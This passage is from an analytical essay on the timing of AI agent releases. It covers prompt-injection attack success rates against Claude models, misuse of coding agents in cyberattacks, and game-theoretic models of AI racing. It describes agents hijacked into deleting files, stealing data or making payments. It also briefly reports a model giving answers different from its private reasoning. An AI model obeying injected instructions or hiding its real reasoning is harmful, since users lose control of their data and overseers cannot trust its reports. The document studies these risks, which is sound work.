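His best guess for *c* was 0.5, and he thought a late day was probably worth about twice as much for technical safety work (*v* = 2). That gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, or no net gain or loss. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to 0.8 if *v* stays at 2. He also thought late days could be worth far more than double, especially for policy, since governments react mostly to what AI can visibly do. If *v* is 4 and *c* is 0.5, each day of acceleration brings a net gain of one day.

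The value of *c* depends on how neglected the work is. Its average over every kind of AI progress must be zero, as Christiano noted, because speeding everything up by a day brings the end a day closer. It is positive for neglected areas and probably negative for crowded ones. Agents were neglected in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all competing over them. The overhang argument supports the October 2024 launch fairly well, but gives much less support to anything Anthropic has done since then to speed up agents.

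Christiano's position also supports publishing information about agents more strongly than it supports selling them. He was ambivalent about faster progress on agents and said he would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety. His main argument was that accurate information about AI helps developers take suitable precautions and helps governments respond. His self-described wild guess was that these benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration. An evaluator's report or a public demonstration can provide some of the same information as a product without putting the agent on sale.

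Christiano was also relaxed about agents because those of 2023 worked in steps that a person could read. He thought getting more out of such steps was safer than training a larger model whose workings nobody understood. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the quickest way to build agents would be to train them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to check. Training has moved a long way in the direction Habryka expected. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Claude still wrote out its reasoning, as Christiano had hoped, but it sometimes gave a confident answer that its reasoning did not support and, more rarely, an answer different from the one it had privately reached.

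### Gradual exposure compared with one late jump

A hypothetical example shows what the timing argument depends on. A company plans three generations of a model, each more powerful than the last. Its agent has eight weaknesses, and each unrepaired weakness causes one failure in every generation the company sells. A failure does 1 unit of harm with the first model, 10 with the second and 100 with the third. After selling each generation, the company repairs half of the remaining weaknesses. It can sell the agent from the start or wait for the third generation.

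| Generation | Harm per failure | Early release: failures | Early release: harm | Late release: failures | Late release: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 8 | 800 |
| Total | | 14 | 248 | 8 | 800 |

Early release causes more failures than waiting but less than a third of the harm. This result depends on the harm per failure rising steeply from one model generation to the next. If every failure did 1 unit of harm regardless of the model, early release would cause 14 units of harm and waiting would cause 8.

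If the company learns nothing and repairs nothing, the total for early release is 8 + 80 + 800 = 888 units, which is worse than waiting. The total is the same if the company makes repairs but its lessons don't carry over because each new model has new weaknesses. With these numbers, though, the company needs to repair only about 6% of the weaknesses per generation for early release to be better than waiting.

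Two other changes to the example weaken the argument more. First, a company that waits can still hire people to attack its agent in private. If two rounds of private testing find as many weaknesses as two generations of public use, only two weaknesses remain at the late release. They do 200 units of harm, less than the 248 from early release. Second, the example leaves out the race. Suppose an early launch makes everyone hurry, and the strongest models arrive with so much less preparation that each failure does 400 units of harm instead of 100. Early release then does 8 + 40 + 800 = 848 units of harm, and waiting would have been better.

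The case for early release therefore depends on whether a company learns things from public use that it does not learn from private testing, whether those lessons still apply to stronger models, and how much the launch speeds up the race. Anthropic's record since 2024 provides evidence about the lessons.

### OpenAI waits

OpenAI faced the same choice and held back. Shortly before Operator launched, The Information reported that prompt injection was the reason for the delay (Landymore, *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*). An OpenAI employee explained that an agent in control of a computer meets more attacks as it browses and can do far more damage once an attacker has taken it over. Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude reportedly surprised some OpenAI staff, who thought Anthropic had acknowledged the danger and then done little more than advise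 developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

These were anonymous remarks about a competitor, so they should be treated with some caution. They also leave out the difference in customers. An attacker who hijacks a developer's empty virtual machine gains very little, whereas ordinary subscribers would want OpenAI's agent to shop and book things for them, and a company can reasonably demand more protection for those subscribers. Still, both companies had identified this specific danger, and OpenAI was the one that waited, even though it had no special claim to caution.

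The delay did not solve prompt injection. Operator's approval requests and password handovers limit the damage from a successful attack but do little to help the model recognise one. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. If that is right, a company cannot wait for a full solution before releasing an agent and has to decide how much protection is enough.

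### Anthropic's published attack rates

Anthropic has published many measurements of how often prompt injection works against Claude. The tests changed almost every time, so the figures do not form a single series.

Anthropic published the earliest attack figures for its browser agent with the Claude for Chrome pilot in August 2025. Willison (2025) gave the company credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Anthropic had tried 123 test attacks, and 23.6% of them succeeded when Claude worked autonomously without extra protection. Such an attack might get an agent to delete files, steal data or make a payment.

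Anthropic published a more systematic comparison when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the setup Anthropic had originally launched, which used Claude Sonnet 4, and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The company wrote that a rate of around 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

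Most of the improvement in the same comparison came from software around the model, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan incoming text and images for hidden commands. When Anthropic kept the old Sonnet 4 model and changed only the safeguards, the rate fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. Changing only the model lowered it to 7.6%.

In June 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a browser 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Both figures match the system card, the safety and performance report that Anthropic published with the model in May. The figures, which made the trend look worse, come from a much harder test than the one in November. Opus 4.8's hijacking rate on the previous version of the test was near zero, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new methods in more complicated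 web pages. It kept 129 of the resulting test environments out of the models' training and made ten attempts in each.

The attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per environment. Without safeguards, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded, but at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 3.9% of the environments. These results are for the model with thinking on, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before acting. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded.

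In July 2026 Anthropic reran the 129 environments for Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the November and July tests. The July figures are for models with thinking on.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, automated attacker | Sonnet 4, original setup | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5, new safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% |
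| 2026, attacks by professionals | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| 2026, attacks by professionals | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| 2026, attacks by professionals | Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 2026, attacks by professionals | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026, attacks by professionals | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% in auto mode |
| 2026, attacks by professionals | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% in auto mode |

Auto mode is the strongest protection that Anthropic offers in its browser products. It has two layers, and an attacker has to get past both. The first flags incoming web pages and files that seem to contain hidden instructions, and the second blocks dangerous actions before Claude takes them.

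The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it comes from the safest configuration and a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's professional testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, so someone attacking Opus 5 directly might find better ones. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of those agents encounter, a result of zero could not rule out a success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. However, Anthropic points out that its testers had many tries and could tune their attacks to the test, which real attackers usually cannot do.

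Agents that operate a desktop remained vulnerable for longer. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attack on such an agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke through in 78.6% of test cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In May, the figure with safeguards for Opus 4.8 was again 57.1%, or eight cases out of 14. For Opus 5, it was one out of 14. Anthropic had released this ability in October 2024, and for most of the next two years a persistent attacker had a good chance of breaking through.

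### Did the lessons carry over, and did they need a public release?

The safeguards carried over well from one model to the next. In November 2025, the new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded to between 1.4% and 2.4% for all four models Anthropic tested. In July 2026, auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5 and cut the success rate for the older Opus 4.8 to 0.08%.

The models' own resistance carried over much less reliably. Without safeguards, 5.9% of the browser attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview, but 29.7% succeeded against its successor, Mythos 5. A model can be unusually robust in one setting and weak in another, though, as Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a different injection test, run by the security firm Gray Swan. In coding, the success rate for single attack attempts rose from 2.34% against Opus 4.7 to 7.03% against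 Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this increase and defended Opus 4.8 as a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

This pattern partly supports the timing argument, because a company that starts early can build defences around its models and keep them as the models change. But not every user gets those defences. Computer use first reached the public through the API, and VentureBeat noted that developers who use the model that way do not get the same protection as users of Claude in Chrome and Cowork, the products to which the 0.5% rate applies.

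It is harder to show that Anthropic needed a public release to learn any of this. Anthropic credited its progress by November 2025 to training on simulated attacks, better classifiers and human experts who attacked the agent. A company can do all of this before a public release, and Anthropic ran the same browser test on Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. The 23.6% figure also came from Anthropic's own testing, before the pilot had produced any results.

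Public use probably contributed in less direct ways. According to Anthropic, human attackers consistently found more creative methods than automated ones. A released product attracts more human attackers. Having paying customers also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to fix the problem, and the company linked the wider release of Claude for Chrome to the better results. Yet it has not published how many weaknesses it learned about from real users, which would be the most useful figure for judging the timing argument. The falling attack rates show that Anthropic improved after it released its agents, but they are much weaker evidence that the release caused the improvement.

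### Misuse by the users themselves

Prompt injection is comparatively easy to learn from because the developer and the user both want to stop it, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two serious cases of misuse involving Claude Code. In August it described a criminal who had used the agent to break into organisations, steal their data and demand payment. In November it described an espionage campaign in which Claude Code had done most of the work against about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

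Permission prompts and sandboxes do not help in such cases, because the attacker approves every step and controls the sandbox. The developer has to recognise a criminal whose requests may look much like a security tester's, and any rule strict enough to stop the criminal will also obstruct the tester. The victims were organisations that had never agreed to be put at risk so that others could learn.

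Supporters of early release can reply that they wanted this kind of warning. Anthropic noticed the campaigns, closed the accounts and published what it had learned while its agents still needed human direction. The same campaigns run with a model from late 2026 could have been far worse. That is a fair point about timing, but in 2024 Anthropic had presented early release as a way to face problems while the stakes were low, and a foreign intelligence operation about a year later is a serious harm to accept for the sake of learning from it.

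Election meddling, one of Anthropic's original concerns, shows how quickly the low-stakes period can pass. In October 2024 Anthropic said computer use was not advanced enough to add much to existing risks, but it still monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media. By May 2026 Anthropic was testing whether its models could run a whole online campaign to depress voter turnout on a simulated platform. A version of Opus 4.8 without most of the usual training to refuse harmful requests met 73.3% of the criteria for success, compared with 41.8% for Sonnet 4.6. That version of Opus still needed substantial human direction for many steps, and the ordinary version refused almost immediately.

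So protection against this kind of misuse now depends mainly on Claude's refusals, which have improved unevenly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 still occasionally helped with extreme requests, including some about weapons, even when the user didn't use elaborate tricks. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any of the models it was compared with. Anthropic has learned here too, but refusals have to keep improving as its agents become more capable.

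### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to release nothing

One safety-focused lab began with the opposite plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's history, SSI had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and planned to sell nothing before building it. SSI called this "scale in peace". Over the next two years it published no research, and its website had little more than a short mission statement and an invitation to apply for jobs.

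In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever answered. He still saw much merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", which might affect SSI's plans. He added that even on the direct route the company would release its system gradually, so the open question was what to release first.

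Sutskever's reason was that people, including most of those who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine powerful AI. He thought an essay about a future system persuades few people, whereas watching a system do something is "incomparable". He predicted that companies would become much more cautious about safety once their systems began to feel powerful. His argument is close to Christiano's case for sharing information, and his change of mind carries some weight because he had built a company on the opposite plan. But the argument mainly supports showing people AI, and a convincing demonstration might achieve much of that without a product.

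Patel's argument applies more directly to products. He could not think of another engineering field in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and Linux has fewer easily found bugs, because people used them, saw them fail and corrected the faults. The comparison works as long as the failures are survivable, and nobody could learn from one that ended human control over AI. Patel's examples therefore favour releasing agents while their mistakes are still recoverable, as Anthropic argued in 2024, but they don't show that releasing them later would be safe.

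SSI has at least shown that a lab can pay for research without selling anything. Sutskever told Patel that it had raised $3 billion. He said rivals' larger budgets gave them less of an advantage than it seemed, because much of the money went to running products, sales staff and engineers who added features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion by late August 2026, when investors and journalists were expecting its first model. Few founders could raise that much on their reputation. More than two years after SSI was founded, the public had learned almost nothing from it about how its AI behaves.

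## A simple model of an AI race and what a cautious leader changes in it

The arguments for leading and for releasing early both weaken if Anthropic's launches make other companies hurry. But people use "speeding up the race" for at least five different changes in what companies do:

- They reach a given level of AI capability sooner.
- They release what they already have sooner.
- They invest more in AI overall.
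- They move staff and computing power from one product to another.
- They do less safety work for each step of progress.

A company can release a product sooner, or move staff to it, without increasing its total investment. Suppose a developer has a coding agent that only its staff use, and it plans to release the agent in September. A competitor launches a similar product in February, so the developer releases its agent in April instead. If it trains no model sooner, hires nobody and still runs every safety test it had planned, only the release date changes. If it also moves fifty engineers from an image generator to the agent, programmers get a better product and illustrators get a worse one, but total investment stays the same.

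Releasing an AI system earlier does not by itself bring dangerous AI closer, although it can do so indirectly if the new revenue pays for a larger model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release decision on its own. Two companies each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and each decides whether to release it at once or test it privately first. If being first wins customers, both may release too early. But if the two systems probably share the same flaws and private testing is unreliable, each company is tempted to wait and see what happens to the other's product, so a launch by one can give the other a reason to delay.

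*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer on average, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, because companies can spend the extra on both. Dividing the same resources among more companies raises the risk, since each then puts a larger share into speed.

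### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the model that most later work builds on. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ* |
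| *µ* | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| *s* | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| *c* − *s* | A team's score; the team with the highest score wins |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The lead, or the best team's capability minus the second-best team's |

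The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the follower decides whether to overtake.

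1. The follower has to make up the whole gap Δ by cutting precautions, so it wins only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ.
2. If it goes just below that level, its expected payoff is almost exactly *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

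The leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the follower has a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the result is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

If enmity is 0, the follower never gains by overtaking and the leader can choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining that at this level the gain from winning does not make up for the follower's extra risk. This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving a rival that weighs the danger sensibly a reason to overtake. If the rival were determined to take no precautions, the leader would have to lower its safety to *s* = Δ.

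### A larger lead or an angrier rival

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of up to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At that level, overtaking (0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2) and yielding (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) are worth the same to the follower. The table shows how a launch might change this.

| Effect of the launch | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
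| No launch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader pulls further ahead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The rival copies the product and catches up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The rival minds losing more | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader pulls ahead and the rival minds more | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Anthropic's defenders expect its launches to bring in customers and money that extend its lead, while its critics expect rivals to copy the products or become more desperate not to lose. Both views fit the model. Unless the lead is already large enough for the leader to choose total safety, a launch makes the race safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity.

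The model also shows why a cautious lab might want a lead, since a leader that is too careful for its position can raise the risk of disaster. If a leader with the starting numbers insisted on a safety level of 0.5, its rival would do better by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to just over 70%.

The effects of dropping out are less obvious. In a race of two, the remaining team has no competitor, so it takes every precaution. With three teams, the result depends on how close the other two are to each other. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the capabilities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The strongest team leads by 0.2 and can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If it leaves, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and can maintain 0.2. If the weakest team's capability were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the new leader could maintain 0.8, so the strongest team's departure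 would make the race safer. Good intentions play no part in these results because the model gives every team the same values and the same skill at turning precautions into safety, an assumption Anthropic's supporters would dispute.

Nobody has measured a real lead or enmity on these scales, and people disagree even about whether leads in AI last. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. Choi and colleagues describe several advantages to being first, including data from users and the difficulty of switching once an agent has learned a customer's habits.

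### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone's capability is fixed. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
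| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. The usual result is a stronger argument against founding another frontier lab than against any one product launch, unless the new lab replaces one that would otherwise have existed.

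The modellers were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has to do the same. When enmity and *µ* are both low, though, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Since a launch shows rivals what a company can do, the model seems to give a cautious lab a reason to keep quiet about its capabilities.

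That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the team with even the slightest advantage wins the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race in which luck also affects the outcome. Teams that learn they are close in ability still cut corners on safety, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. When small leads are not decisive, the second effect is stronger, so openness about capabilities makes the race safer.

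Information also helps when companies can react to each other over time instead of choosing a safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both can keep racing until disaster, because neither expects its rival to notice in time if it stops. A company that strongly suspects its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop.

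### Does one company's caution spread?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, treat safety as a collective action problem. Companies would all prefer a world in which everyone develops AI responsibly, but each may gain by cutting corners. Let *p* be the chance that a rival acts responsibly. A company should do so too if

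*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, responsibility pays if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to reciprocate. If a booming market for agents raises the reward for cutting corners alone from 3 to 3.5, the required chance rises to 67%.

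By this reasoning, a safety-focused lab can help by making its intentions easy to verify, but can do harm if it makes rivals doubt them. Askell and colleagues note that both trust and distrust can build on themselves. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, since a small betrayal can then change who wins. This agrees with the formula Δ/*e*, in which a small lead allows little safety.

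Recent models disagree about how far one careful company can slow the others. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. The commitment has to be credible, though, and Anthropic has already dropped a promise to stop unilaterally.

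Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a more mixed answer. In this model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, while all labs share the risk of catastrophe. If one lab in an even race slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps when there are three labs, and more than eight times when there are four.

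Gan also compares a race among three labs with a rule that sets the same pace for all of them. Racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that best serves the labs' joint interests, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but in this scenario a shared rule achieves much more than one company's restraint.

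In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. A lab that shares better safety methods still lowers the risk, but its rivals offset about a quarter of the reduction by going faster.

A leader may also slow down out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies in a setting where safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. In one possible outcome, the leader goes a certain distance beyond that level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. This pattern can arise only if the danger is large enough. When the danger is low, both companies race, and at intermediate levels of danger either outcome is possible.

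Hidden progress makes such pauses harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A safety-focused lab that launches promptly keeps less of its progress hidden. This is a reason for early release, though publishing test results would have the same effect.

In an experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) paired participants in a game with an uncertain number of rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves added to the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

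They then analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people to look for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns emerged after the original predictions had failed, so they need a new test. If the patterns hold for companies, a lab that pulls ahead might take fewer risks while leading the rivals behind it to take more.

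### What the models leave out

That last possibility cannot matter in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because only the winner's AI can do harm. But a badly protected agent from the third-placed company can still delete files or leak data. When Emery and colleagues let the losers' precautions affect the outcome too, the race became more dangerous the more the outcome depended on those precautions.

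The Armstrong model also leaves out rivals that imitate good practice. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so a follower never adopts a safeguard just because the leader has shown that it works. In reality, some safeguards slow development very little, and a few make a product more attractive. The teams in the model also can't learn from releasing a system, because they race only once and the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster. Choi and colleagues include this kind of learning, but in their model a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm.

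Regulation is easier to add to the model. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because rules, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety. Suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.5 in the two-team race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. Because the follower can't go below 0.5, the leader can raise its own level from 0.4 to 0.7 and still win. The follower's expected payoff also rises, from 0.2 to 0.35. Companies could therefore sincerely want such a rule while refusing to meet its standard on their own.

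Every team in the Armstrong model knows exactly how safe its own AI is. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident company may invest too little in precautions or release a system that causes unintended harm. Suppose a leader doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and thinks its safety level is 0.8, but its precautions are only half as effective as it believes. Its real chance of disaster is 60%, the same as for a leader with a lead of 0.2 that judges its own safety accurately.

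## How rivals responded to Claude Code and computer use

Journalists know a good deal about how OpenAI and Google reacted to Claude Code, because staff talked to them and leaked internal messages. They know much less about the response to computer use, where the evidence that rivals were reacting is still mostly timing.

### Computer use

There is no known inside account of OpenAI or Google starting work on a computer-using agent because of Anthropic's launch in October 2024. Both had probably started already, since OpenAI had an agent, Operator, whose release it delayed, and Google had Mariner ready within seven weeks of Anthropic's launch. Anthropic may still have shortened OpenAI's delay by showing that a company could offer such a product without a scandal, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much longer it would otherwise have waited.

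A clearer response came in April 2026, when OpenAI let Codex work in the background on a user's computer, with a cursor that clicks and types. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) presented the update as a move against Anthropic, whose coding agent most businesses were thought to prefer. But OpenAI had sold computer use in various forms since January 2025. The update added this existing ability to Codex, the product where OpenAI faced the most competition, which was over coding.

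### OpenAI's sprint in 2025

Rivals responded faster to Claude Code. OpenAI formed a "sprint team" in March 2025, soon after the Claude Code preview, to ship a coding agent within weeks, according to Zeff's March 2026 account in WIRED, which drew on more than 30 interviews.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer on the project, described the sprint that July after leaving the company. Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost* quotes him at length. He wrote that Codex went from its first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. It launched on 16 May, so the first line was written around 28 March, a month after the Claude Code preview. The team worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and most weekends too, "because every week counted". On the last night, French-Owen and four colleagues stayed until 4 a.m. to get the software running.

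Zeff's reporting and French-Owen's diary agree on the timing and the urgency, so together they are some of the best evidence that a rival hurried. But in those passages French-Owen did not name the competitor that made the timing urgent. Codex also differed from Claude Code in that it worked on a copy of the code in the cloud. OpenAI's closer match was Codex CLI, the terminal agent it released in April. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI set aside $1 million to get developers to try it, in grants of $25,000 in API credits.

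OpenAI also tried to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI code editor, for $3 billion, but the deal fell through. The bid shows how much OpenAI wanted a strong position in coding, but Cursor's success could explain it just as well as Anthropic's, because an editor is closer to Cursor's product than to Claude Code.

Developers quickly took up the cloud version of Codex, which produced more than 630,000 public pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) in its first 53 days, or about 12,000 a day. According to Zeff, use of Codex was still only about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 but reached about 40% by January 2026. If use of Claude Code grew in those months, use of Codex grew more than eightfold.

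Codex kept growing after that. OpenAI counted 1.6 million users at the start of March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*), and later that month it reported more than two million a week, roughly four times as many as in January. Claude Code was already a large business by then, with annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Anthropic.

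### The "wake-up call" of March 2026

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's recent gains should serve as a "wake-up call", the Wall Street Journal reported. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz, which cited the Journal. Simo added that OpenAI was acting as if it faced a "code red", and that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were deciding which projects mattered less.

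A remark to employees is better evidence of a company's motives than a press release, because the speaker has less reason to flatter the company. Simo had some reason to exaggerate the threat, though, since she was preparing staff for cuts. She was also concerned about rivals other than Anthropic. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) notes that Altman had reportedly declared an earlier "code red" in December 2025, after a new version of Google's Gemini topped public rankings. OpenAI then set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT.

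OpenAI soon began making cuts. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the company shut down its video generator, Sora, after Simo's message. By late August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), OpenAI was also winding down a partnership with Disney and its Atlas web browser. It had merged the product and computing teams behind Codex and ChatGPT and brought Codex's abilities into a new office product, ChatGPT Work.

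Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps and fallen behind where it wanted to be, both in its products and in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's annualised revenue had by then passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI. Those totals cover everything the two companies sell, not just coding agents, but they help explain why OpenAI gave up products it had once launched prominently.

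One small episode shows how closely OpenAI was watching Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic offered the maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of its $200-a-month plan. By 7 March OpenAI had launched a comparable offer, with the same length and monthly price (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's offer almost certainly prompted OpenAI's, but OpenAI's response only made an existing product cheaper for a small group of programmers.

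### Google's strike team

In April 2026, about ten months after Google released Gemini CLI, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had assembled a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to make its Gemini models better at programming. Google's researchers had come to believe that Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pretraining for Gemini, led the team, which focused on long tasks such as writing a program from scratch.

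Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. Brin wrote in an internal memo that to win "the final sprint" Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into the main authors of its code.

Most published accounts of the memo rely on The Information's reporting, so they add little independent confirmation. Bloomberg had its own sources. Bloomberg Law's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind rivals such as Anthropic and were bringing together some of the company's scattered coding projects to move faster. Current and former employees and executives described growing concern, especially inside DeepMind.

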